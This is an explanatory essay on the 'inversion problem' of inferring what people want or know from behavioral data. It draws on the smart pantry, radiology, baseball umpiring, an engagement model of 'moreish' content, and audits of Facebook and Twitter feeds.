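# The Inversion Problem: Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan on Inferring Mental States Instead of Predicting Behavior

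## The argument: behavior is evidence of what people want or know

Much everyday software predicts people's behavior. A video service predicts which film a subscriber will start, a social network predicts which posts a user will comment on, and a program that reads X-rays predicts what a radiologist would have written. Engineers build such systems from behavioral data, meaning records of what people did, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases and an expert's diagnoses. An inversion problem arises when engineers want to know a mental state that those records don't contain, such as what the user wants or what the expert would conclude on reflection. They then have to infer the mental state from the behavior, which requires some account of how mental states produce behavior.

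Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Inversion Problem*. Jon Kleinberg is a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Jens Ludwig works on public policy at the University of Chicago. Sendhil Mullainathan was then at Chicago's business school and Manish Raghavan at MIT's. *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published the paper online in December 2023 and in its September 2024 issue. The paper makes an argument, reports no new experiment, and partly aims to recruit psychologists to help design algorithms. It draws its examples from feeds, shopping and expert judgment, and does not discuss language models. Later research on inferring users' motives from records of their activity, such as *Behavior Latticing* (2026), cites it.

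"The Inversion Problem" contrasts two cultures of using data about people. In the psychology culture, which is more than a century old, researchers collect data to test and improve theories of the mind. In the machine-learning culture, engineers collect behavioral data on a huge scale to predict what people will do, and with enough data they feel little need for theory. Kleinberg and colleagues do not dispute that the predictions are often good, but they object that good predictions hide a failure to capture people's mental states. Engineers check an algorithm by comparing its predictions with further behavior, so an algorithm that captures the behavior but misses the mental state passes all their tests.

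### Prediction and inversion

The paper opens with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of something the owner had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and will finish any bag within reach. Before getting the pantry, the owner dealt with this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos disappear fast, the pantry orders more of them, and then larger bags, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

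The pantry in that story made no forecasting error. If the manufacturer wanted only to increase eating, the pantry would be a success, because it would face what the authors call a pure prediction problem, in which the measured behavior is itself the thing one wants to know. A baker deciding how many loaves to bake tomorrow also faces one. But the manufacturer wants owners to stay glad they have the pantry and recommend it to friends, and for that goal the same eating records pose an inversion problem. The authors suspect that inversion problems are more common than pure prediction problems, perhaps by a wide margin, and say they struggled to think of cases where behavior plainly mirrors a mental state. Their suspicion rests on that search for examples, and nobody has made a count. They also acknowledge that a company that wants only to maximize clicks has no inversion problem, even if its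 users do.

The term "inversion" comes from the natural sciences, and Kleinberg and colleagues use sonar as their model for it. A submarine crew can't see outside, so it sends out a pulse of sound and records how long the echo takes to come back. The distance to the object is half the echo time multiplied by the speed of sound in water, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. If sound travels at 1,500 meters per second, an echo after two seconds puts the object 1,500 meters away. In colder water, the same echo time means a different distance. Echo times clearly have to be interpreted before they describe what is in the sea. Kleinberg and colleagues think people overlook the same need with clicks, because a click seems to have a meaning already.

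Collecting more clicks probably wouldn't solve the problem, because different mental states can produce the same behavior. Behavior *b* depends on a mental state *m* and on circumstances *c*, such as tiredness or an open bag on the table. This can be written as *b* = *f*(*m*, *c*), though the notation is not from the paper. With more records, an engineer can estimate more precisely how often *b* happens. But someone might eat Doritos often because they like them a lot and have ordinary self-control, or because they like them mildly and have poor self-control. More records of the same kind would fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the engineer has to know something about *f*, which is a matter of psychology. Records of a different kind can help, and the paper's proposals rely on combining several behaviors with surveys of what people want.

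Giving the algorithm several goals at once doesn't help either. A navigation program can balance a short route against saving fuel, once someone decides how much distance to trade for how much fuel, because both quantities are in the data. A pantry algorithm that balanced the owner's eating against the grocery bill would still have no data on the owner's regret, however the goals were weighted.

Engineers who skip the inversion are relying, knowingly or not, on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. The economist Paul Samuelson made an early case for it in 1938. It appeals to economists because they don't have to speculate about what goes on in people's heads, and to engineers because behavioral data is abundant. *Human bias in algorithm design*, a 2023 comment by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, including Kleinberg, Ludwig and Raghavan, calls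 this reliance outmoded. It points to Netflix subscribers who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. It also says that surveys can't simply replace behavioral data, since people often cannot explain their own preferences. In one sentence, the comment extends its criticism to ChatGPT because large language models learn from biased user behavior, but *The Inversion Problem* does not extend it that far.

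### Automating experts

For experts, the mental state to be inferred is a considered judgment. Developers who want to automate X-ray reading usually train an algorithm to predict radiologists' diagnoses from the images. They seldom have more objective data to train on, since even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion. They then test the algorithm by measuring how closely it matches radiologists' diagnoses of new images. Kleinberg and colleagues object that a hospital wants the radiologist's expertise, and that a diagnosis made on a particular occasion can fail to reflect it. Radiologists may neglect how common a disease is, or feel that a sick patient is due after a run of healthy ones. In one experiment, a large share of radiologists failed to see a picture of a gorilla that researchers had superimposed on an X-ray.

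Fatigue is the simplest example in *The Inversion Problem*, which puts the increase in errors at the end of a shift at up to 25%. Kleinberg and his colleagues know of no algorithm automating medical judgment that corrects for it, and developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working. The review they cite for the figure, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton's *Fatigue in radiology* (2019), describes mixed evidence. Among trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours, 2% of reports from the last two hours had serious discrepancies between first and final readings, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. An analysis of 2.9 million examinations also found more serious discrepancies late in shifts. But a randomized trial in English breast screening, with data from over a million women, found no sign that readers missed more cancers as they worked through a batch of about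 35 mammograms. These results are compatible, because the trial tested fatigue within a batch rather than over a long shift. At one hospital, described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than by day, but its night staff had fewer reports to read per hour and compulsory rest before and after. Developers therefore cannot apply the same 25% correction to all late readings. The right correction depends on the hospital, the task and the reader, and calculating it requires the data on working hours that developers typically do not collect.

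Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, so umpires' calls can be checked against a written standard. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire must call it a strike if it passed through that zone. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a robot umpire that learns from umpires' calls instead of from the rule book. It would learn the zone umpires actually call, which the baseball analyst John Walsh mapped in 2010 as an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rule book's.

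The zone also changes size with the count of balls and strikes. With two strikes and no balls, when the batter is one strike from being out, the zone that umpires call is only about two-thirds as large as with three balls and no strikes, as the statistician Gelman (2016) reports. Observers have offered at least three explanations. *The Compassionate Umpire*, by Walsh in The Hardball Times, attributes the change to unconscious sympathy for whoever is behind. The researchers Green and Daniels think umpires avoid calls that decide the outcome. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Do We Shy Away From Pivotal Calls?*, they found that with two strikes the most biased umpires almost always call a ball on some borderline pitches that would otherwise have an even chance of being called strikes, and that the effect grows when the umpire has to hurry. Guy Molyneux, whose theory Gelman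 favors, says umpires reason that a pitcher with three balls will probably throw a strike, so a close pitch probably was one.

All three explanations predict the shrinking zone, but they call for different corrections. If umpires see the pitch correctly and adjust the call out of sympathy or reluctance, an engineer who wants their real judgment should remove the effect of the count. If Molyneux is right, the call is already their best judgment, and removing the effect of the count discards information they had good reason to use. The time-pressure result seems to support the reflex explanation, but an umpire who reasons about the pitch would also have more cause to rely on expectations after a hurried glance. So the calls alone are not enough to determine what the umpire thought. Baseball can do without the answer because cameras track where the ball went, but radiology mostly has no comparable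 way to check a judgment.

Kleinberg and colleagues' only empirical example of automated expertise having real consequences is a 2021 study of knee pain by Mullainathan and four other researchers. The researchers wanted to explain why Black patients in the United States with osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, report much more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse, or the grades miss something inside it. The standard grade runs from 0 to 4, and doctors developed it decades ago on white British patients.

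The researchers had X-rays of 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, along with the pain score each person reported for each knee. They trained a neural network on the images from 2,877 people to predict reported pain, with radiologists' grades as a secondary target, and tested it on the remaining 1,295. On a 100-point pain scale, the gap between Black and other patients was 10.6 points. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among knees with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

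| Gap in reported pain | Share the radiologists' grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Less and more education | 8% | 30% |

Part of the unexplained pain was visible in the knee. When the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data, the network's advantage over the grade in explaining the racial gap fell from almost five times to 2.3 times. The grade matters because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a new knee. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. The network was still a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade.

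As a check on their method, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grade, and it did so very well. A hospital that judged an algorithm by its agreement with radiologists would have been pleased with that version, even though it would have missed what the grade misses. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this failure but attribute it to clinicians' implicit biases, which the study does not separate from the shortcomings of the grading scale. A rested, careful and unprejudiced radiologist using a scale that leaves out the relevant features would have missed them too, so recovering that radiologist's considered judgment would not have helped much. It helped to train the network on what the patients themselves reported.

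Kleinberg and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of harm for experts comparable to the Facebook audit they cite for feeds, but they say there is every reason to expect substantial harm. The knee study makes that plausible for one grading scale. However, they cite no deployed system that made patients worse off by learning experts' fatigue or gambler's fallacy.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

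A knee in an X-ray has a definite condition, whatever the radiologist says about it. It is less clear that people have settled preferences that an engineer could infer from their eating or scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. These are the preferences of what many psychologists call system 2, which is slow and deliberate, as opposed to system 1, which is quick and impulsive. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

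Seven years earlier, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) had attacked a very similar idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They were writing about welfare economics, but their objection applies to algorithms with little change. Many behavioral economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. This method, called preference purification, assumes, they argue, that each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology keeps the agent from acting on them. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. System 2 doesn't fit the description, because it probably evolved as a late addition that helps the older, automatic system out of difficulties, and nothing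 guarantees that it has coherent preferences of its own.

Both sides cite an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, even when the delivery time was the same. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as part of the evidence that people choose one thing in a "hot" state and want another in a "cool" one. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of day is a poor reason to choose differently, but deny that this shows whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

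They develop the point with two imaginary characters, Joe and SuperReasoner. Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but flawless reasoning, memory and self-control. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit, but no formula determines how he should weigh them. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, depends on which food is at the front. In that case Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit, and any such preference an engineer reports is made up.

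The objection does not apply to every case. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has made a mistake, and that a model with two selves may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. The owner of the smart pantry is rather like that drug user, having decided to keep only small bags in the house before any engineer had a theory about it. Someone who spends an evening on a feed and has never tried to cut down gives much less evidence about what they want. Calling this person's deliberate self the real one is a value judgment, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason for caution when they note that in familiar surroundings automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones.

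Some economists prefer to rely on choices and have built alternatives. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel first discard choices made with impaired attention or control. They then rank one option above another only if the person's remaining choices agree across circumstances, and otherwise leave the options unranked. Sugden would respect people's choices without asking what lies behind them. Defenders of true preferences can reply that these may vary with context, so that a person truly wants the news at breakfast and a comedy after work. The dispute has continued. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, did not fully endorse the approach they had criticized. A later paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, presents an impossibility result about purification.

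Infante and colleagues also allow an approach that would suit an engineer. A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on, may tidy those answers into a workable model, provided the doctor does not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The designer of a feed could likewise rank posts by what users say they value when they have time to think, and openly defend this as a choice about which of a user's judgments should count. Kleinberg and colleagues already grant that true preferences can't be measured, so they would give up little by describing inversion this way, though they would lose the parallel with sonar, which detects a submarine that is at some definite distance.

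## A model of engagement that rises while users get less from it

A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022; *Management Science*, September 2024) to introduce a mathematical model of the smart pantry's mistake. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims only to benefit its users, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

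As in *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues count the preferences of system 2, not those of the impulsive system 1, as the user's own. The algebra is the same if system 2's preferences are only what the user would endorse on reflection.

### Wanted items and extra items

A user of the imaginary platform looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe the session:

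- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants items.
- *W* is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

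System 2 can make the user leave only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. It also decides whether the user opens the app, taking into account the items the user will sit through because of system 1.

While system 2 still wants items, each one has a net value of *v* − *W*. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, which adds up to an average of 1/(1 − *q*) wanted items. After that the user would like to leave, but stays for as long as each item appeals to system 1. The chance of at least one extra item is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and the sum is *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items on average. Extra items have no value to system 2 and still cost *W* each. For someone who opens the app, then:

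expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

A user who foresees a loss stays away and gets zero, so:

expected utility = max((*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*), 0)

Suppose *W* = 1 and *v* = 2, so each wanted item is a net gain of 1 and each extra item is a net loss of 1.

| *q* | *p* | Average session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
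| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a platform lengthens sessions from five items to ten by raising *q*, its users' utility doubles, but if it does so by raising *p*, their utility falls to zero. Its engineers can't tell from session length alone which change they have made. If they then raise *p* slightly further, engagement drops from ten items to none because the user goes "cold turkey", even though a long run of earlier changes appeared successful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, if *p* is the only thing a platform can change, sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user's utility reaches zero.

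### The content a platform can choose from

Engineers control *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, by choosing features such as topic, length or format, each of which brings some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the full set of combinations open to a platform its content manifold. A host can safely refill a salad bowl whenever it is empty, since salad is nutritious and not very moreish, but can't safely do the same with chips. Online platforms have more options than either host, and the authors compare them to a host who could bioengineer chips to make guests eat as many as possible.

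Moreish content can be good for users, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in the example above *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. With *q* at 0.8, utility rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.9, where sessions average 13.6 items. On this manifold, users would be worse off on a platform that removed everything moreish than on one that allowed some of it, and worst off on one that maximized session length.

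Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximizes engagement gives users less utility than the content that is best for them, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. If *v* drops to 1.3 while *q* rises to 0.9 and *p* stays at zero, sessions grow from five items to ten and utility falls from 5 to 3, even though nobody acts on impulse. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility. They did not measure whether any real platform meets those conditions.

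### What a little more data can reveal

Platforms already survey some users about their satisfaction, but far too few to rank every post by the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to determine which kind of manifold a platform is on. If *q* is larger than *p*, a very long session consists mostly of wanted items, and beyond some length satisfaction rises with session length. If *p* is larger, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. The survey answers would distinguish the two ten-item feeds in the table, because satisfaction would rise with session length on the feed with *q* = 0.9 and fall on the one with *p* = 5/6.

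Engineers could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. Users of both feeds average ten items, but those on the moreish feed wanted only five. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing this regretted use, because people who never open the app have none.

Counting visitors helps too, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In the example with *q* = 0.8 and *v* = 2, people open the app if their *W* is below 2 when *p* is zero, but only if it is below 1.25 when *p* is 0.75. A change that drives some people away while lengthening the sessions of those who remain is a warning sign, and a platform that looks only at its active users will miss it.

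Interface changes can also serve as tests. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to take over, so if many users leave as soon as one appears, the content before it was probably moreish. Autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, raises *p*. If it increased viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, engineers could infer that gossip is more moreish. Both inferences depend on an assumption about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and engineers can't get that assumption from viewing records.

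In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers had 38 Netflix users turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days while another 38 left it on. Turning it off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17 minutes, with no clear change in the time between sessions. A fall in *p* would produce this pattern. But the drop in viewing doesn't show that the lost minutes were unwanted, just as long sessions don't show that people enjoyed them. Before the experiment, 95% of the participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and they were split on whether autoplay was worth having.

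Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the model to the number of suggestions a platform shows at once. Showing more suggestions improves the best option available to system 2, but it also makes it more likely that a thumbnail will catch system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of catching system 1, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five suggestions and 89% with ten. A platform that uses tests to find the number that produces the longest sessions will tend to show more suggestions than is good for its users. The authors found exceptions, because users who fear getting drawn in may become pickier and leave sooner.

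### Experiments on cutting back

In their paper on the model, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up or reduced social media as evidence that something is wrong with platforms. They say that these people did not seem less happy, and that some seemed happier. *The Inversion Problem* claims without qualification that disconnecting makes people happier. Both papers rely on a 2016 study by Morten Tromholt and on a larger experiment by three economists, but the larger experiment did not disconnect anyone from social media.

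Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, update their account of that larger experiment, which they ran in 2020 and published in 2022. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

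From these responses Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Their statistical model differs from the one described above, but the result can be roughly translated. With *q* at 0.8, extra items make up 31% of a session when *p* is about 0.7. In the example with *v* = 2, the user would then get a little over half of the utility available at *p* = 0, so opening the app would still be worthwhile. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it.

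The experiment is good evidence of overuse but weak evidence about happiness. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The participants were adult volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the platforms. The researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

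Experiments in which people leave a platform bear more directly on the claim in *The Inversion Problem*. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose, again by 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about the news. Allcott et al. (2025) compared people who deactivated for six weeks before the 2020 election with people who deactivated for only one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, although Reason (2025) noted that the Instagram result is not significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

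Reviews that pool many such experiments disagree. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles and found a gain in well-being of 0.17 standard deviations, which they consider only weak support for restricting use. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 preprint covering 35 experiments, mostly on college-age people, found a gain of 0.36, but results varied widely between studies. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) reviewed studies of complete abstinence and, according to PsyPost, found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

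Even a small average gain from quitting conflicts with the model. It assumes that people foresee their own lapses and open the app only if they expect a visit to be worthwhile, so taking the app away could never make them better off on average. If some people do feel better without Facebook, they may have misjudged what they were getting from it. Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated their future use. Or people may stay because their friends do, and would be happier if everyone left together. The model can't represent this because it has only one user.

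The model also leaves out habit, although use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit matters. It treats items as independent draws from an unchanging pool, whereas real feeds adapt to what people have just watched. Kleinberg and colleagues checked one alternative, in which items gradually lose value over a session instead of becoming worthless at a random moment, and users behaved in much the same way.

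### Bad models and bad incentives

A simpler explanation for unsatisfying feeds is that platforms make money from people's attention and have little reason to care whether those people enjoy themselves. Regulators have moved toward this view. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the finding "categorically false". In November the Commission issued another finding, against the app's main feed, and an official described the target as "a business model", according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The Commission says TikTok had noticed some of the problems in its own risk assessments. If so, the company was not simply misled by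 its engagement data.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave incentives out of their model. Their platform gains nothing from wasting users' time, yet it can still end up giving them nothing. An altruist who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder a feed by what its user engages with would make the same error. Better incentives alone would therefore not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues allow that profit may be a large part of the problem, but argue that regulators would still need a model of users to decide which practices to restrict. Allcott and colleagues run into this difficulty when they discuss the law. They want to distinguish addictive features, which people would rather do without if they chose in advance, from features that are merely engaging, but both kinds increase the time people spend.

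In the model, a greedy platform and a well-meaning one that trusts session length choose the same content, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at their feeds. If a survey showed that long sessions leave people dissatisfied, the well-meaning platform would make its feed less moreish, while the greedy one would do so only if it expected enough users to quit.

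## What asking people adds to watching them: Facebook, Twitter and MovieLens

Researchers can test whether a feed gives people what they want by asking them about the same posts that the algorithm has ranked. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook in *Automating Automaticity*. Two of the four authors, Ludwig and Mullainathan, also co-wrote *The Inversion Problem*, which relies on this audit for its main evidence about feeds. The audit tested for prejudice rather than overuse. People tend to favor members of their own group, and psychologists have found that they do so more when they act quickly, without deliberating. An algorithm trained on quick, automatic behavior should therefore learn more favoritism than one trained on deliberate behavior, and more than its users would endorse.

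### Rushed choices in the laboratory

Agan and colleagues first ran online experiments that controlled how hurried people were. Each participant chose four films from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. The researchers showed each film with a real review, under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time. Others had five minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. Because the names were random, differences between the films could not explain any preference for films recommended by one's own group.

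In the first experiment, with 981 participants, rushed people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the reviewer seemed to belong to their own group, compared with a usual rate of about 18% for other films. The difference among unrushed people was 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table, where it is not statistically significant. The second experiment used 753 white men, to make a participant's own group easier to define, and did not replicate the result. The difference was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for unrushed ones, neither statistically significant.

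The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and had both rank films for the same new participants. The rankings were biased in both experiments, and the bias was larger after training on rushed choices.

| Own-group advantage | Rushed choices | Unrushed choices | Ranking learned from rushed choices | Ranking learned from unrushed choices |
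|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.1 points | 0.9 or 1.4 points | 2.7 slots | 1.0 slot |
| Second experiment | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 3.3 slots | 1.9 slots |

Agan and colleagues give two reasons why an algorithm can show a bias that is undetectable in the choices it learned from. Single choices are noisy, but the algorithm averages over many of them, which makes a small difference easier to detect. Ranking also ignores the size of a difference. If the algorithm predicts a 13.1% chance that someone will pick one film and a 13.0% chance for another, it always ranks the first one higher. Both points are correct, but they apply equally to a difference that arose by chance. The significance tests seem to treat the trained algorithm as fixed, so they don't show whether an algorithm trained on 753 other men would have had the same bias. The second experiment therefore supports the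 theory less strongly than its rankings suggest.

A third experiment tested how such a ranking affects people's choices. All 757 participants were white men, and they chose in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and the others saw them ranked by the algorithm trained on rushed choices. The own-group advantage was under one point with random order and about four points with the algorithm's order. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the algorithm ranks other groups' recommendations lower, and people then favor their own group among those they see.

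### The Facebook audits

Between March and October 2020, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens with research assistants over Zoom and went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7, and the assistant noted the poster's apparent race. On average, users wanted to see posts by people of their own race about as much as posts by people of other races. But among posts with the same rating, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 slots higher.

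A post rated one standard deviation higher gained 1.69 slots, so sharing the user's race had about 70% as large an effect. The shift is still modest in a list of 60, raising a post's chance of being among the first ten by 2.2 percentage points, from about 17%. In India, where the researchers recruited 200 users and defined groups by religion, the gap was 1.11 slots, with no clear effect on the chance of reaching the first ten. Kleinberg and colleagues write that Muslim friends' posts are "much lower in the feed" for Hindu users, which overstates a shift of about one slot.

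For comparison, 436 of the American users also reviewed 60 suggestions from People You May Know, which recommends new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The theory therefore predicts less bias in the suggestions, and the audit found no detectable gap. The American estimate rules out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 slots, while the less precise Indian estimate allows for one as large as 0.84.

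Kleinberg and colleagues treat the contrast between the two algorithms, together with the laboratory results, as evidence that automaticity contributes to the bias. Agan and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that the algorithms differ in other ways. News Feed ranks posts from existing friends, while People You May Know ranks people the user has not yet befriended. News Feed may also favor friends with whom a user often exchanges comments, and those friends may more often share the user's race. However, the gap remained among posts from people outside the family.

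The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. Suggested friends from the user's own group had almost the same average position as other suggestions even before any adjustment for familiarity, so the choice of question did not hide a gap between them. But the researchers did not ask users whom they would like to befriend, so it is unclear whether users wanted an even-handed list.

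Users might have overstated their interest in other groups' posts to seem unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues did not tell them the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide a preference, a user would have had to keep a running tally over dozens of posts. The researchers add that the same dishonesty should have distorted the results for People You May Know. That argument is weaker, because saying that you know someone reveals little about prejudice.

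The paper reports that own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The first two figures come from 654 users and the last from only 102. The last figure may also not be comparable with the others. Among all the posts by people in these feeds, 60% were own-group, about the same share as among interactions. The two lower percentages probably count company posts as well, which belong to no group. If so, the rise to 59.9% may only mean that users react to people more than to companies. The gap of 1.19 slots does not have this problem, because the researchers calculated it from people's posts alone.

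### Ranking tweets by what readers say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's algorithm, which ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The tweets the algorithm chose were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side.

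Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the 20 or so collected. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than the algorithm's feed. It also contained less hostility between political groups, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

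On Facebook, users' stated wishes showed less favoritism than the feed did, but on Twitter they led to more of it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own race automatically and their own political side partly on purpose. In that case, a platform that inferred its users' considered preferences perfectly would still show them fewer posts from political opponents. Better inference wouldn't help someone who objects to that outcome, because they object to the preferences themselves.

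The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without any increase in own-side content. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also put together news feeds that kept a similar level of exposure to opposing views, even though their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than random feeds did.

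### From a small survey to a whole feed

Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs survey answers from only a small sample of users:

1. The platform asks some users how much they want to see particular posts, and records whether they engage with those posts.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the gap between engagement and stated preference from features of the user and the post.
3. They apply the model to all posts, including those nobody has rated, and move each one up or down by the predicted gap.

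The method works to the extent that the gap follows a pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a survey showed that 50-year-old owners of smart pantries deeply regret their Doritos while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, the manufacturer could apply that pattern to owners it never surveyed. Engineers also don't need to know in advance which groups the algorithm disadvantages, as long as the recorded features are related to group membership.

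Meta, which owns Facebook, already does something similar. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that appears between short videos and asks how well the last video matched the viewer's interests. Engineers trained a small model to predict the answers from the main system's predictions of behavior, and the small model's score now raises or lowers videos in the ranking. The model identified videos that matched viewers' interests with 63.2% precision, up from 48.3% for the earlier rule of thumb. In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%.

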